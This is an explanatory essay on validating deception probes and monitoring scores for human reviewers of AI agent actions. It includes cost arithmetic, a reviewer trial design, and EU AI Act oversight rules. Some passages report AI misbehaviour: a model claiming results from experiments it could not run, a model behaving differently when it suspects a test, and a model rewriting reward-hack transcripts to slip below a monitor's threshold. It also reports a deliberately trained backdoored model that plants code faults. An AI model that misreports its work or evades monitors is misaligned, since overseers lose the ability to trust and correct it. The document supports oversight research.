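Suppose an agent requests approval for 200 actions a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes about 33 hours. If a probe flags 2% of the actions, each flag takes another half-hour to check, and reviewers still read every action, the probe adds two hours of work a day. If unflagged actions could be approved without review, reviewers would read and check only the four flagged ones, which would take less than three hours.

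To see what the extra hours achieve, suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they read. A working year of 50,000 actions would then include five harmful ones.

| Rule | Reviewer hours a year | Harmful actions missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read everything | 8,800 | 0.5 |
| Clear readings approve, recall 94% | 670 | 0.8 |
| Clear readings approve, recall 40% | 670 | 3.2 |

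With 94% recall, the one-way rule is hard to defend for routine work. It takes reviewers more than 8,000 hours a year and prevents about one harmful action every four years, and they could probably prevent more harm by spending that time elsewhere. With 40% recall, the rule prevents almost three harmful actions a year. That may be worth the time if a harmful action could leak a customer database, but not if the worst outcome is a deleted test file.

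So there is a good case for letting a well-validated score clear some routine items. The difficulty is knowing that the score really has 94% recall on the cases that matter. Four kinds of evidence would justify an exception:

1. *Someone can find out whether the score was right.* An agent's false claim that its tests passed meets this condition, because the log shows the results. A hidden goal doesn't.
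2. *Recall is high on realistic bad cases.* To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a probe has to catch 59 out of 59 independent bad cases. If it misses one, the company needs 93. People who had no part in building the probe should supply the cases.
3. *A random audit of clear readings finds very few problems.* By the rule given earlier, finding none in 3,000 puts the rate below about one in 1,000, assuming that the auditors recognise the problems they see.
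4. *The harm is small and reversible.* The cost of a missed case then has a known limit.

Even when all four conditions are met, the company should approve a narrow class of items in writing, set an expiry date and keep reading a random sample of the items, perhaps 5%. The decision to release a new model doesn't qualify, because the model may have hidden goals, which fails the first condition, and a mistake may be hard to reverse.

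### How Anthropic uses internal readings in release decisions

In its 2026 documents, Anthropic treats internal readings as one kind of evidence among several. According to a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability work, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that a severe and pervasive fault is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and the alignment assessment is only one of them. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

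Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) shows how the company uses the readings. A Claude-based investigator examined transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, and looked for places where the descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, which people reviewed. Each pattern was rated on a five-point scale for how much the readings revealed about the model's motives.

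In one coding session, the model reported that a new strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The decoded activations described the model as inventing the experiment. An attentive reader could have caught this from the transcript alone. A second case was much harder to detect from the text. In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model behaved well, but the readings suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. Its written reasoning mentioned that possibility only briefly and much later.

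Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. But the investigator worked on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and the activations all came from an early snapshot of the model. The readings therefore helped explain suspicious behaviour, but they couldn't show that unflagged transcripts were free of problems or that the released model had the same internal states. Anthropic also cautions that its assessments "may be fooled by a sufficiently clever model".

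By November, the company was turning such readings into a number. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, which means that the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell from the 43% whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

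An earlier experiment came closer to answering that question. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested and rerunning the audits. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are better evidence about the audit's reliability than a count of suspicious transcripts. But Anthropic notes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real.

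### A trial with reviewers

A company that plans to show a score to its own reviewers should run a trial first, because the published experiments don't cover approval decisions like theirs.

The trial needs transcripts that are known to be bad. For example, an agent can be instructed to carry out a hidden side task, or it can report that its tests passed when the log shows they failed. A careful reader must be able to find the fault, or everyone will miss it whatever the screen shows. The company mixes these transcripts with a larger number of harmless ones. It randomly assigns its usual reviewers to three groups.

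| Group | Display on bad transcripts | Display on harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Nothing | Nothing |
| Correct score | High reading | Clear, with the usual share of false alarms |
| Falsely clear score | Clear reading | Clear, with the usual share of false alarms |

Comparing the first group with the second shows how much a correct alarm helps, and comparing it with the third shows how much harm a missed alarm does beyond the probe's failure to help. Reviewers in the third group might notice that flags appear only on harmless transcripts and start to ignore the display. To prevent this, the company can give them a few extra bad transcripts with correct flags and leave those transcripts out of the analysis.

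Reviewers should know in advance that the trial includes planted cases and that the display can be wrong, but not how often. No real approval should depend on their answers.

The main outcome is the share of bad transcripts that reviewers approve. The company should also record how often they stop harmless ones, how long they spend on each transcript and which parts of the log they open. If reviewers in the third group never open the passage that shows the fault, the green reading has probably made them check less. If they open it and still approve the transcript, they may be explaining the fault away because the score is low. Shorter logs or a required reading list might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

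### How many judgements the trial needs

Suppose reviewers without a score miss 10% of bad transcripts, and the company wants to detect a rise to 25% in the group with falsely clear scores. With miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of judgements of bad transcripts needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Here,

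*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 100. Judgements of harmless transcripts don't count towards this total, because those transcripts contain no fault to miss.

A trial of this size can't detect small effects. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% would take about 680 judgements per group. If two groups of 100 each missed ten bad transcripts, the true difference could still be about eight percentage points in either direction. A result of "no significant difference" therefore wouldn't show that the display is safe.

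The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. Several judgements by the same reviewer aren't, because a careless reviewer tends to miss many cases and a careful one few. If each reviewer judges *k* bad transcripts, and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the company has to multiply the number of judgements by

1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*

With 20 bad transcripts per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 290 judgements instead of 100, which takes 15 reviewers. Using one reviewer for all 100 judgements would raise the factor to 10.9, so those judgements would provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, so the company should estimate it in a small pilot before fixing the size of the trial.

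The full trial would take 1,500 hours of reviewing. With three groups of 15 people and one bad transcript in every ten, reviewers would read 9,000 transcripts at ten minutes each. Making a third of the transcripts bad would cut the time to 450 hours, but reviewers who keep finding faults will probably stay more alert than they would at work, so the trial could underestimate false reassurance. A company with only a few reviewers could instead show each of them all three displays on different transcripts. This removes most of the effect of differences between people, although a reviewer who catches a false reading early may treat later readings differently.

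### From the trial to a decision

The trial gives a miss rate for each display, and the probe's recall determines how often reviewers will face a correct alarm or a false clear reading. If *m*₁ is the miss rate after a correct alarm and *m*₂ the miss rate after a falsely clear score, the overall miss rate with the display is

*r* × *m*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *m*₂

Suppose reviewers miss 10% of bad transcripts without a score, 2% after a correct alarm and 25% after a false clear reading. With 94% recall, the overall miss rate is 0.94 × 2% + 0.06 × 25% = 3.4%, so the display prevents about two-thirds of the misses. With 40% recall, the miss rate is 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 25% = 15.8%, which is worse than having no display. Under these assumptions, the display reduces misses only if recall is above about 65%.

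A probe can therefore provide real information and still make its users' decisions worse. In that case the company could keep the probe but show reviewers a message only when the score is high. Reviewers may come to treat the absence of a message as an all-clear too, so this version needs its own test.

Developers can also plant known cases to test automated monitors. Anthropic tested the monitors that check its training episodes on a varied set of known reward hacks, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. The monitors detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to treat them as severe. The researchers then let Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks up to 50 times, with access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks then fell below the threshold for severe issues. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because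 it doesn't train its models against these monitors. Still, the test shows that measured recall can depend heavily on whether the bad cases are written to avoid detection.

### What makes a validation void

Test results apply to a particular model in a particular setting. Any of four changes should void them, and the display should then show "no valid reading" until someone repeats the relevant tests.

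| Change | Why the old results may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New model version | The same probe weights may pick out something different in the new activations |
| New kind of task | The evidence may appear in other parts of the text, or the harmless cases may look different |
| Changed system prompt | The prompt may activate or hide a behaviour, as the customer tier did in the Bird Labs model |
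| Use of the score in training or selection | Developers may keep the versions that the probe fails to catch |

Even a new tool can count as a change of task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put faults into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the company's alignment audit failed to detect it. Anthropic notes that such a model would do no harm in the ways the company currently uses models internally, but that a new tool or a change to the software around the model could trigger the behaviour.

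Training a model on the score is risky because it rewards whatever lowers the score. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion. A low score after such training could reflect either one, so the company can't assume that recall figures measured beforehand still hold.

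Selecting among models can do similar damage, even without training on the score. Suppose a company makes five versions of a model, all with the same hidden goal, and releases one that gets a clear reading. If the probe has 40% recall and its errors are independent, a single version has a 60% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.40⁵, or 99%. Even with 94% recall, the chance rises from 6% for one version to 27% for five. Errors on similar models are probably not independent, which would make these increases smaller. Overseers would not see the problem if the log recorded only the version that passed.

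Anthropic tries to avoid this by separating the evidence it uses to find faults from the evidence it uses to fix them. It reports that it doesn't train against activation-based monitoring, and it holds back its audits and deployment monitoring as a "test set". When these reveal a problem, staff build a separate, simple evaluation to develop a fix, and take the training data from a third source. Anthropic acknowledges that the findings still influence training indirectly. A company that follows this approach should record each time a reading leads to a change in the model, and treat later readings from the same probe as weaker evidence.

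### The log and the schedule

A log must record where the probe ran as well as what it found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A log that recorded only alarms would have looked the same as if all that traffic had been harmless.

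For each decision, the log should contain:

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, probe, system prompt and tools | To identify which tests apply |
| Reading, pooling rule and threshold, or the reason for no reading | To reconstruct what the reviewer saw |
| Reviewer's first judgement, where the procedure requires one | To see whether the score changed the decision |
| Passages opened and time spent | To notice if reviewers start checking less |
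| Decision and the evidence for it | To find approvals that rest on the score alone |
| What happened afterwards | To provide labelled cases for the next test |

A separate total should show how much traffic the probe scored, how much it skipped and why. For a model release, the log should also list every version the company tested and rejected.

Some faults can appear overnight and others develop over months, so the checks need to run at different intervals. The following schedule would suit a system that handles thousands of items a week.

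| When | Check |
|---|---|
| Daily | Score 20 stored transcripts again and compare the results with the saved values |
| Weekly | Compare the share of flags and the share of unscored traffic with earlier weeks, and read a random sample of clear readings |
| Monthly | Plant known bad transcripts in the review queue |
| Quarterly | Measure recall and false alarms on new bad cases |
| Yearly, or after a redesign | Repeat the trial with reviewers |
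| After any change that voids the validation | Repeat the affected tests before the display returns |

The daily check catches software errors, such as a display that attaches scores to the wrong transcripts. The weekly count can reveal an unannounced change. If a probe normally flags 2% of 10,000 transcripts, the count will usually vary by chance between about 172 and 228. A count of 300 would mean that the traffic, the model or the probe has changed, but a normal count doesn't show that recall is still high.

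Planted transcripts measure reviewers' performance between trials. The system must block any planted action that a reviewer approves. With 100 planted cases a quarter and ten misses, the 95% range for the miss rate is roughly 5% to 18%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious decline but not a small one. Reviewers should see their results soon afterwards so they can learn from them.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

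Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, known as automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)). They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking account of the available interpretation tools and methods (Article 14(4)(c)), and to disregard or override it.

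An unexplained "deception 0.12" would be a poor way to meet these requirements, and a card like the one in the previous section would do better. But the Act doesn't specify a format or require a company to use probes.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include certain products under EU safety law, or their safety components, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 doesn't cover every decision to release a general-purpose language model, for which the Act has a separate chapter. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain that if another company builds such a model into a recruitment tool, it is responsible for making the tool comply. That company may struggle to get the technical information it needs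 from the model's developer. An internal score would make it more dependent on the developer, because it can't build or test a probe itself without access to the model's activations.

The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI embedded in products, Leaseurope gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Machinery is an exception because the amendment removes products covered by the Machinery Regulation from the Act's direct application and lets the European Commission set AI requirements for them under that regulation instead, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

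*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions how much the awareness requirement will achieve. The requirement falls on the provider, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload, motivation and management also affect it. That organisation has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary skills. Awareness may also not be enough, since the warning in Li and colleagues' experiment hardly improved people's decisions.

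Enforcement is difficult too, because proving that someone relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many oversight decisions nobody can establish what the right decision was. Planted transcripts have known answers, so a company that logs how reviewers handle them with and without the score would have direct evidence of whether the display causes automation bias.
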